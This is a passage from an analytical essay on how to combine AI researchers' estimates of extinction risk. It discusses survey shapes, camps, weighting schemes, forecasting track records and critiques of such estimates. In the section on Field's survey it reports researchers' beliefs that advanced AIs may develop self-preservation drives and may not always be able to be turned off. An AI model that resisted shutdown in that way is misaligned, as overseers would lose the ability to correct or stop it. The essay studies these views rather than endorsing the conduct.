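That prediction is uninformative if we sort people into groups by their estimates. Suppose we divide the ten-answer panel at 10%, with six experts below and four at or above. The division accounts for 51% of the variance in their answers, but cutting a single bell curve down the middle accounts for 64% of its variance, and cutting a perfectly even spread down the middle accounts for 75%. We have to define the groups by something else, such as people's jobs or their views of how AI will behave.

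Groups can also differ without producing two peaks. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, a gap that Kauk describes as roughly an order of magnitude. In log-odds, the gap is 2.1 units. When two equally large groups have bell curves of the same width, their combined answers have two peaks only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so each group's standard deviation would have to be below about 1.05 units here. The AI experts disagreed much more than that, judging by the range of 0.49% to 10% that Grace and colleagues cite for their median. The combined forecasts would probably form one broad hump, even though knowing a forecaster's group helps predict their answer.

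### Peaks depend on the scale

The number of peaks in a chart of estimates can change with the scale. For example, six estimates might be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. In a chart with one bar for every ten percentage points, four of them fall in the first bar and the 50% looks like an outlier. In log-odds, the six are almost evenly spaced, about 2.3 units apart.

The percentage scale can also create peaks. Suppose the answers form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 50%. If the standard deviation is more than about 1.4 log-odds units, the same answers have two peaks on the percentage scale, one on each side of 50%. This happens because the percentage scale squeezes the ends together, so the unlimited range of log-odds above 99% fits into a single percentage point.

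In the ten-answer panel, the result depends on what the two experts who answered 0 believe. Among the other eight answers, no gap is wider than 1.8 units of log-odds. If the two believe 0.1%, they are 2.3 units below the next answer, which is not much wider than the other gaps. If they believe one in a million, the gap is 9.2 units, and the obvious division would be between people who think extinction is practically impossible and everyone else, rather than between those below and above 10%.

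Round numbers create false peaks on either scale. The median answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 5%, so at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% in between. People who believe 7% probably round it to 5% or 10%, so the gap in a detailed chart would be weak evidence of a border between unworried and worried researchers. A peak at 50% would be suspect too, because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999.

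Statisticians have formal tests for whether a set of answers has more than one peak. The best known is the *dip test*, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. It starts from a curve that shows, for each possible estimate, the share of people who answered that figure or less. If the answers have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and then flattens. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the actual curve and the closest curve of that shape, and a large dip is evidence of more than one peak. Answers given in round numbers make the curve jump, which can produce a large dip even when there is only one real peak. A fair test would compare the dip with those from simulated answers that have one peak and are rounded in the same way. Whoever runs the test would also have to choose between percentages and log-odds before starting.

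### The shape of the 2023 answers

Grace and colleagues report no test for two peaks in their paper's main text or in its appendices on methods and participation, but they have made the anonymised answers public, so others could run one. The paper's chart of answers about long-run outcomes shows 800 randomly chosen respondents as vertical bars, sorted from most optimistic to most pessimistic. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, arranged the 2022 respondents' answers in a similar way. Two camps would appear as two level stretches with a steep step between them, but a group who all answered 5% followed by a group who all answered 10% would look much the same.

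The published percentages are enough to draw a rough histogram for the "extremely bad" outcome. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the last column is calculated as if all answers fell between 0.1% and 99%.

| Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents | Share per percentage point | Share per unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 42% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% | 4% | 27% |
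| 10% to just under 25% | 28% | 1.9% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |

The answers have only one peak whether they are plotted as percentages or log-odds, although its location changes. As percentages, they are densest near zero and become steadily sparser at higher values, while in log-odds they are densest between 5% and 25%. The answers are grouped into bands wide enough that they could hide a second peak, for example at 50%, or a separate group at zero.

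Respondents do not seem to divide into two camps on the survey's other questions either. When Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster", so most were near the middle. Grace and colleagues also think a single scale from optimism to pessimism is too simple to describe their respondents' views, because most of them gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

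The estimates that 59 safety leaders gave before their summit in February 2026 showed a hint of a second peak. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and a smaller cluster answered 50% or more. This is weak evidence of two camps, because the group was small and 50% is a popular round number. Even if the split were real, both camps would consist of people who take the danger seriously.

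### Tools and agents

Field has more direct evidence on whether researchers' beliefs cluster. His 111 respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Field calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of statements, and linked two statements if the correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance.

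He found two clusters. In the one he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own and that we could always turn them off. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These views were related to what respondents wanted for the future. Those who wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive soon rated the statement that we can always turn AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted anyone to build such AI rated it 1.8.

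However, these are clusters of statements, not of people. If pupils who like physics tend to like maths, and pupils who like drama tend to like painting, the subjects form two clusters even if most pupils are lukewarm about all four. A correlation of 0.25 is also modest, since the answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variance in the answers to the other. It could easily arise without camps. Suppose researchers' general levels of worry about AI form a single bell curve and account for a quarter of the variance in the answers to each statement. Any two statements would then have a correlation of 0.25 in size, positive if they are in the same cluster and negative if they are not.

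Field's own percentages suggest that many people hold beliefs from both clusters. 77% of his respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Answers also weren't concentrated at the ends of the scale. The standard deviation would be 2 if answers were split evenly between 1 and 5, and 1.41 if they were spread evenly over all five options. For the most divisive statement, about turning AIs off, it was 1.32. This doesn't rule out milder camps, because an even split between 2 and 4 would have a standard deviation of only 1.

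A respondent's job predicted some of these beliefs much better than others.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers differed sharply from the others about whether the risks are overstated, but hardly at all about self-preservation, one of the main beliefs in the "agent" cluster. Perhaps many of the others expect such drives but think engineers can control them. The comparison is fragile, though, because judging by the published percentages and averages, there were only seven or eight safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the survey.

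Field reports attitudes but no extinction estimates, so he can't show that researchers' estimates have two peaks. To find out whether researchers fall into two groups, someone would have to ask them for probabilities as well as beliefs, and check whether a model with two kinds of people fits the answers better than a model with a single scale of worry.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

The least concerned of Field's respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Among those at least fairly familiar with *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought that we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field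 suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If he is right, a modest reasoner has reason to trust the sceptics less.

These results depend on very few people. Only about two dozen respondents knew scalable oversight that well, so 15% of them is about four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, but the few safety researchers could explain nearly all of it. They were about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement with that view was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is plausible for jargon from their own field, the correlation would be about this size even if familiarity made no difference among other researchers.

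The concerned respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have had the general public in mind.

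The 2023 survey gives little support to the idea that unfamiliarity makes researchers dismiss the danger. Respondents who had given smarter-than-human machines little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. AI Impacts included people in this group only if the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Those who had thought about it a lot had a somewhat higher median on the extinction questions, but both groups had a median of 5% on the question about long-run outcomes.

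The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A researcher may have thought about AI risk for years without coming across the term "instrumental convergence". Someone can also put extinction at 5% and still call the risks overstated, if they are thinking of people who say 50%. The 2023 survey is more relevant to a modest reasoner, who wants probabilities, and it also had far more respondents.

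### Joining the field because of worry

Even a strong link between knowledge and concern wouldn't show that knowledge causes concern. People often go into safety research because they are already worried, and then learn its vocabulary. Sceptics have little reason to learn it. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and someone who believes that is unlikely to read papers on how to control it. Similarly, most astronomers couldn't explain what astrologers mean by a "cadent house", but this ignorance isn't why they reject astrology. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because scientists have tested astrologers' predictions and found them wrong, but nobody can yet test the predictions about extinction.

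Selection can create a large gap between groups of researchers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 40% and the other 900 put it at 3%. Half of the worried researchers go into safety work, but only nine of the others do. The 59 safety researchers then have an average estimate of 34%, which was also the average at the 2026 summit, while everyone else averages 5%. Nobody learned anything or changed their mind, so an outsider who took the higher figure to be the result of closer study would be mistaken.

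The Harvard audience is a more extreme case. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the audience's high estimates before the talk partly to self-selection. It also cites a changed question, answers in ranges instead of exact numbers, and more than two years of AI progress since the 2023 survey.

Safety researchers could be a self-selected group and still be right. Some may have joined the field because they examined the arguments carefully and found them sound, in which case their views deserve extra weight. To separate the effect of learning from that of selection, an experimenter would have to assign some researchers at random to study the subject and then compare their estimates with those of the rest. Field's reading experiment was a brief version of this. It found no clear effect, which counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only need to hear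 the arguments, but reading one passage for a few minutes is weak evidence of what a year of study would do.

### Counting heads or counting camps

Suppose, despite this mixed evidence, that the ten-answer panel does form two camps, divided at 10%. The six experts in the lower camp average 2.2%, and the four in the upper camp average 37.5%. Someone who defers to them by taking a weighted average of these two figures must decide how much to trust each camp. Weighting the camps by size puts 40% of the trust in the upper camp and gives 16.3%, the average of all ten answers. Trusting the camps equally gives 19.8%. Putting 90% of the trust in the lower camp gives 5.7%, and putting 90% in the upper camp gives 34%.

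The argument for giving each camp equal weight is that members of a camp may have adopted their views together and share the same errors, so a bigger camp doesn't necessarily offer more evidence. Suppose a donor pays for four more people to work on AI safety, and all of them hold the upper camp's average view. If each researcher gets equal weight, the deferent credence rises from 16.3% to 22.4%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If each camp gets equal weight, the credence is 19.8% both before and after the hires.

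But equal weight per camp makes the result depend on where we draw the line.

| Boundary | Lower camp | Upper camp | Weight by heads | Equal weight per camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1% | 2 experts, mean 0 | 8 experts, mean 20.4% | 16.3% | 10.2% |
| Between 5% and 10% | 6 experts, mean 2.2% | 4 experts, mean 37.5% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Between 10% and 20% | 7 experts, mean 3.3% | 3 experts, mean 46.7% | 16.3% | 25% |
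| Between 40% and 80% | 9 experts, mean 9.2% | 1 expert, mean 80% | 16.3% | 44.6% |

In the last row, one expert gets as much weight as the other nine together. Giving each camp equal weight is therefore reasonable only if there is evidence for the boundary besides the estimates, such as a belief about AI that everyone in one camp holds and everyone in the other rejects. Field's clusters overlap too much to provide such evidence.

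The camps' sizes can still be evidence of which is right, if researchers chose their camps by looking at the facts. Suppose each researcher independently had a 60% chance of joining the right camp, and the modest reasoner had no prior preference. Each extra member would then multiply a camp's odds of being right by 1.5. The lower camp's lead of six to four would make it 69% likely to be right, and the deferent credence would be 13%. In the 2023 survey, 53% answered below 10% and 47% answered 10% or more, so the same rule would put the odds that the lower camp is right at better than a billion to one. Such a narrow lead doesn't justify that confidence, because the 1,321 researchers read the same work and so aren't independent judges.

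So we have no general reason to prefer either way of counting. But giving each researcher equal weight has a considerable advantage on the present evidence, because the person doesn't have to decide where one camp ends and the other begins.

### When events favour one camp

The division into camps matters more once new evidence arrives. Suppose the upper camp gives some event in the next few years a 50% chance and the lower camp gives it 10%. If the event happens, the odds that the upper camp is the one to trust should rise fivefold. If the camps are first weighted by their number of researchers, the upper camp's weight rises from 40% to 77%, and the deferring person's credence in extinction rises from 16.3% to about 29%, even if neither camp changes its estimate.

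| How the person divides their trust | Before | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| By heads | 16.3% | 29% | 11.7% |
| Equally between the camps | 19.8% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| 90% to the lower camp | 5.7% | 14.8% | 4.2% |
| Unanimous panel, all at 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

The unanimous panel has no opposing camps, so the person cannot shift trust from one to another. The event would change the person's credence only if it changed the experts' credences.

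The credence can't rise above 37.5%, however many such events happen, while the upper camp's average stays at that level. Someone who trusted only the upper camp would still face a lot of disagreement, because its four members' estimates range from 10% to 80%. The standard deviation of those estimates is 27 percentage points, slightly more than the whole panel's 24.

These shifts also depend on researchers' beliefs being clustered. If their forecasts of the event were unrelated to their extinction estimates, we would learn from the event who forecasts such things well, but the credence of someone who defers to them would stay at 16.3%. Before treating a near-term event as a test of the camps, that person should therefore check that the researchers who expected it are the ones who gave high extinction estimates.

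### A credence that neither camp holds

A deferent credence of 16.3% is far from both camps' averages. This is normal when a person doesn't know which of two informed views is right, though some people may find it suspicious to believe a number that neither side accepts. Suppose someone has sent you a parcel, and you don't know whether they used express delivery, which has a 95% chance of arriving tomorrow, or ordinary post, which has a 5% chance. If you think the two equally likely, your credence that it will arrive tomorrow should be 50%. Anyone who knew which service the sender used would disagree with you, but you would still be right to plan around 50%.

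The person may also choose an action that neither camp recommends. Suppose again that extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units. A full precaution means a loss of 200 units and removes the risk, and a partial one means a loss of 60 and halves the risk. The table shows the total expected loss for each option, including the expected loss from any remaining risk.

| Credence in extinction | Do nothing | Partial precaution | Full precaution |
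|---|---|---|---|
| Lower camp, 2.2% | 22 | 71 | 200 |
| Upper camp, 37.5% | 375 | 248 | 200 |
| Weighted by heads, 16.3% | 163 | 142 | 200 |

The modest reasoner should take the partial precaution, although both camps regard that as a mistake. The lower camp would do nothing, and the upper camp would take the full precaution. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a similar choice in 1991. A doctor can give a patient one of three drugs. The first will certainly bring partial relief. One of the other two would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. She should prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain that it isn't the best of the three.

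A listener who hears only the mixed credence, 16.3%, may take it for a third expert opinion and will not know that it should move toward 2.2% or 37.5% as evidence about the camps comes in. The listener also needs both camps' averages and the weights.

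## Whether wide spread goes with large error

A wide spread in experts' answers, such as 0 to 80%, proves that their individual errors are large on average, although a few extreme answers can account for most of that error. The spread can't show whether the experts' average is far from the truth. People often conclude from such a spread that nobody knows, and they may mean either that individual experts are far off or that the average is.

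### What the spread proves

Let m be the mean of the experts' answers, and let y be the outcome, 1 for extinction and 0 for survival. Expert i's error, pᵢ − y, is the expert's distance from the mean, pᵢ − m, plus the mean's own error, m − y. If we square these errors and average them over the experts, the cross terms vanish, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. That leaves

average squared error = squared error of the mean + variance of the answers.

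Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this identity in 1995 in a paper about combining neural networks. The table applies it to the two panels.

| | Average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-answer panel, no extinction | 0.086 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Ten-answer panel, extinction | 0.760 | 0.701 | 0.059 |
| Unanimous panel, no extinction | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0 |
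| Unanimous panel, extinction | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0 |

The divided experts do worse individually than the unanimous ones, but the two means do equally well or badly.

The identity still holds if y is the probability that the evidence supports, assuming there is one. The ten-answer panel's error (the square root of the average squared error) is smallest if that probability is 16.3%, and even then it is 24 percentage points. If the probability is 1%, the error is 29 points, mostly because of the highest answers, since six of the ten experts are within 4 points of 1%. If it is 50%, the error is 42 points. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace remarks that experts whose predictions vary so widely must each be fairly inaccurate on average, but that their aggregate judgment may still be good, and the identity shows why both can be true.

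The mean's error is never larger than the average of the experts' errors, but it can be larger than most of them. If extinction doesn't happen, the seven panel members who answered 10% or less will all have smaller errors than the mean. The identity also holds for ten numbers chosen at random, so the mean's advantage is not evidence that the experts know anything.

### Economists who agree and are wrong

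An error that forecasters share is easier to study in economics, where some surveys ask each forecaster for both a best guess and the probabilities of different outcomes. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, compared the two for American forecasts of inflation and growth in national output. The best guesses tended to lie closer together than the forecasters' own uncertainty would suggest. For example, ten economists might all expect inflation of about 3%, while each thinks it could easily be 1% or 5%. Someone who judged the uncertainty from the best guesses alone would be too confident about inflation.

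Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng gave an explanation in 2010. Part of each forecaster's error is peculiar to that forecaster. The rest comes from events that nobody foresaw, such as a jump in the price of oil, and these throw off everyone's forecast together. If the two parts are unrelated,

total uncertainty = disagreement + variance of the shared shocks.

Suppose the forecasters' best guesses for inflation have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the shared shocks also have a standard deviation of half a point, the total uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 2 points, the total rises to about 2.1, even though the forecasters disagree no more than before. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to uncertainty only while the size of the shocks stays roughly constant. In the American data, Lahiri and Sheng found that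 disagreement and uncertainty moved together only in calm periods.

Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, studied one-year-ahead forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, which gets about 50 responses each time. Forecasters who disagreed more with the others were not noticeably more unsure of their own forecasts. Most of the variation in accuracy came from the date of the survey, because some years are hard for everyone to forecast. Other research is mixed. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive link between disagreement and uncertainty, and a British study found a strong one once its data included the financial crisis.

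Rich and Tracy did find that, within a single survey, the forecasters furthest from the rest were less accurate. But their result compares people who answered the same question, so it doesn't show that a group makes its largest errors on the questions that divide it most. It may not justify discounting the panel member who answered 80% either, because if the group shares a large error, an outlier in the direction of the truth will be the most accurate.

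For extinction, the shared shock might be a discovery that makes advanced AI easy to control, or one that suddenly makes it far more capable. Either would make most researchers' estimates wrong in the same direction, and we can't tell from the spread of today's estimates how large such a shock might be.

### What weather forecasters can check

Weather services run their computer models many times from slightly different starting conditions. The results form an *ensemble*, and forecasters use its spread to judge how far wrong the forecast may be. According to NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, the advantage of an ensemble is that it estimates the unpredictable part of the weather separately for each forecast, whereas simple statistical models treat it as constant.

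Forecasters can check whether the spread is about right. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the condition that a reliable ensemble of n members should meet over many forecasts:

average squared error of the ensemble mean = (n + 1)/n × average variance of the members.

This holds if the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. For the ten-answer panel, the equivalent assumption is that the right probability is like an eleventh answer from the same source as the other ten. The mean would then have an expected error of about 27 points. The formula for repeated thermometer readings gave only 8 points because it assumes the right answer is at the centre of the distribution that the experts' answers come from. The ten answers don't show which assumption is better.

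Even a good ensemble's spread can mislead on a single day. Suppose the spread is correctly estimated at 1 degree on a calm day and 3 degrees on an unsettled one. If errors follow a bell curve, the calm day's forecast will still have the larger error about one time in five. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, note that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and accuracy. They expect the spread to be most useful when it is much larger or smaller than usual, but nobody can know what is usual without a long record.

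Dirkson and Buehner show that an unreliable ensemble can pass the check. If a model makes the weather vary too much, the spread and the error can both be too large and still match. If instead every member is consistently too warm, the error will exceed the spread, and forecasters may conclude that the members agree too closely. Widening the spread would then improve the result of the check without removing the bias, and Dirkson and Buehner warn that such adjustments can make forecasts worse. The same mistake is possible with a group of experts who share an error, because widening the range around their average does not correct the average.

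With enough past forecasts, people can correct for some of these problems. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* combines the current spread with the record of past errors, using a year of forecasts for London's Heathrow Airport. A forecaster might learn from the record that a spread of 2 degrees usually goes with an error of 3, and adjust tomorrow's forecast to match. We can't do this for extinction, because there is no series of past cases in which we can compare researchers' disagreement with their error. The closest substitute is a record of forecasts about AI on questions that now have answers.

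### AI forecasts with known outcomes

By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the forecasts. Four of the outcomes were AI results on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long texts (QuALITY), and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability that each group gave to each of these outcomes.

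| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps experts tend to expect more of whatever technology they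 study, and in AI's case that happened to be right.

Wider disagreement between the groups did not clearly go with larger error. Measured in percentage points, their forecasts were closest on the Olympiad question, where both groups were least accurate, and furthest apart on QuALITY, where both were most accurate. But two small probabilities can't differ by many points, and the pattern disappears when the gaps are measured in log-odds. Four questions are also too few to establish a relationship.

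Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, which is a large gain, but the medians still did no better than a simple algorithm that extended existing trends. Individual forecasters did worse than both that algorithm and one that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but not errors that most forecasters share.

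Someone who defers to both groups might use these results to decide how much to trust each about extinction. The medians for 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so trusting them equally gives a credence of 1.7%. If the four AI outcomes were independent tests, they would multiply the odds in favour of the experts by about 65 and raise the credence to almost 3%. But faster progress than expected probably explains all four. Counting them as one test, with the average probabilities from the table, multiplies the odds by only 2.5 and gives a credence of 2.3%.

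Even this change may be unjustified, since participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. But the resolved questions also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, so a link specific to AI could have gone unnoticed.

### Newer AI forecasts

A later group of forecasters did better on AI benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the newsletter AI Digest. The respondents were unusually concerned about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome.

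| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
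| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark errors were fairly scattered, with two forecasts almost exactly right, one too high and two too low. Revenue was a much bigger surprise, partly because the survey gave everyone an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, from August 2024 instead of December. This is a simple example of a shared error, since it could have misled a thousand more respondents in the same way. But it doesn't explain the whole miss. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

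Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% of 111 did. The revenue misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of misses on separate questions would be, because one surprise caused them all.

The forecasters also underestimated a change more closely related to catastrophe. OpenAI rates its models' ability to help people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts cause such harm. But people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, so the results don't show which group to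 trust.

The most recent test comes from LEAP's survey of April and May 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, AI had made most of the progress that the experts expected by December. The three medians were within half an hour of one another, but all were probably too low, because later models could only raise the year's best result.

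Forecasters' largest errors about AI's abilities, then, have mostly been shared, and have mostly been underestimates. That gives a modest reasoner some reason to expect faster progress than the typical forecaster does. In LEAP, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. If we ignore the scenarios in between, someone who raises their credence in rapid progress from 20% to 50% should therefore raise their credence in such a catastrophe from 3.6% to 6%. But this correction only concerns the speed of progress. None of the forecasts with known outcomes tests whether experts are right about how dangerous AI would be at a given speed.

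### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on extinction estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but they think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions and industrial disasters about whether people will lose control of superhuman AI. Another is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics.

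That leaves a forecaster's personal judgment, which would deserve trust if it had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the exact probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if events of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, telling reliably which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

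Those numbers overstate the problem. They are so large because the two forecasters are predicting different events, and only about one event in a hundred is unlikely enough for the 1% minimum to matter. Suppose both forecasters instead predict the same thousand rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. About five will happen, but the second forecaster will have expected ten. Under the first scoring rule, the better forecaster will then win more than nine times in ten. So we could catch someone who exaggerates the risk of rare but ordinary events. The harder problem is that we lack cases similar to extinction, and someone who judges a thousand rare accidents well may still judge extinction badly.

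Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that extinction estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under a rule with an unlimited penalty for giving a probability of 0 to something that happens, a forecaster whose plausible estimates cover a wide range does best to report the mean of those estimates, which can be well above the median. But a person needs the mean to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, so reporting it isn't exaggeration for that purpose.

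They deliberately leave aside reasons for underestimating the risk, which they find less persuasive. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable principle for politics, but someone forming a credence has to consider errors in both directions. They base their preference for superforecasters' estimates over AI experts' on research in which domain experts forecast worse than trained forecasters. In the tournament's later results, however, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress.

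They warn that forecasts in a future tournament could be closer together even if nobody had learned anything about AI. The tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's long-run forecasts, and its medians are now public, so future participants could start from those figures and make only small changes. A narrower spread therefore need not mean a smaller error.

Shendruk restated the case in September 2026, quoting Narayanan and Kapoor, and added that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Those failed predictions are weak evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would be alive to observe that a prediction of human extinction had been correct.

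### Decisions without an estimate

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim the estimates are reliable, and recommends using them as a reason to study the problem urgently rather than acting on the exact numbers.

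The earlier precaution means giving up 150 units to remove the risk of losing 1,000. Someone who cares only about expected loss and refuses this precaution is acting as if the probability of extinction were below 15%. They don't need an exact figure, because they would refuse at either 1% or 10%. The reply therefore shows that decision-makers have to take a view of the risk, but not that they need a survey's mean.

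Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments should act, and favour policies that make sense over a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Suppose the precaution also brings 140 units of other benefits, such as better computer security. Its net cost is then 10 units, so it is worth taking if the risk is above 1%. Policies like this make the disagreement matter much less. But a government that adopts only policies worth having at zero risk would still refuse the precaution, as if the risk were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. In a comment below the essay, one reader objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about this either, and suggests checking that policies would also help if the risk is high.

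An expert's estimate of extinction risk depends on what the expert expects people to do about the danger. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 20% without strict rules and 2% with them, and is sure that governments will adopt them. The expert will answer 2%. If a government then decided the rules were unnecessary and didn't adopt them, the risk would be 20% by the expert's own estimate. To judge a policy, a government needs two estimates from each expert, one with the policy and one without. The lack of these paired estimates is a serious limitation of the published surveys, though a better questionnaire could fix it.

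Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest as a claim about what governments can justify to their citizens. Someone who defers to AI researchers could accept it and still have a credence of 16.3%, because a person may need a belief to guide their own choices even if they can't demand that others share it.

### Which way ignorance points

People who agree that nobody knows the risk can still draw opposite conclusions. Some say we should assume the risk is very small without good evidence to the contrary, and others say we can't rule out a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks a risk assessment must include the chance that it is mistaken, and that this chance often matters most when the estimated probability is low.

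Suppose an expert's argument implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound and would put the risk at 10% if it were. Their credence should then be about 0.5%, thousands of times what the argument alone implies. Under the same assumptions, an expert whose argument implies 99.99% should come down to about 95.5%, and one whose argument implies 10% should stay at 10%. So doubt about one's own reasoning counts against extreme confidence in either direction, but it doesn't show that estimates in general are too low or too high.

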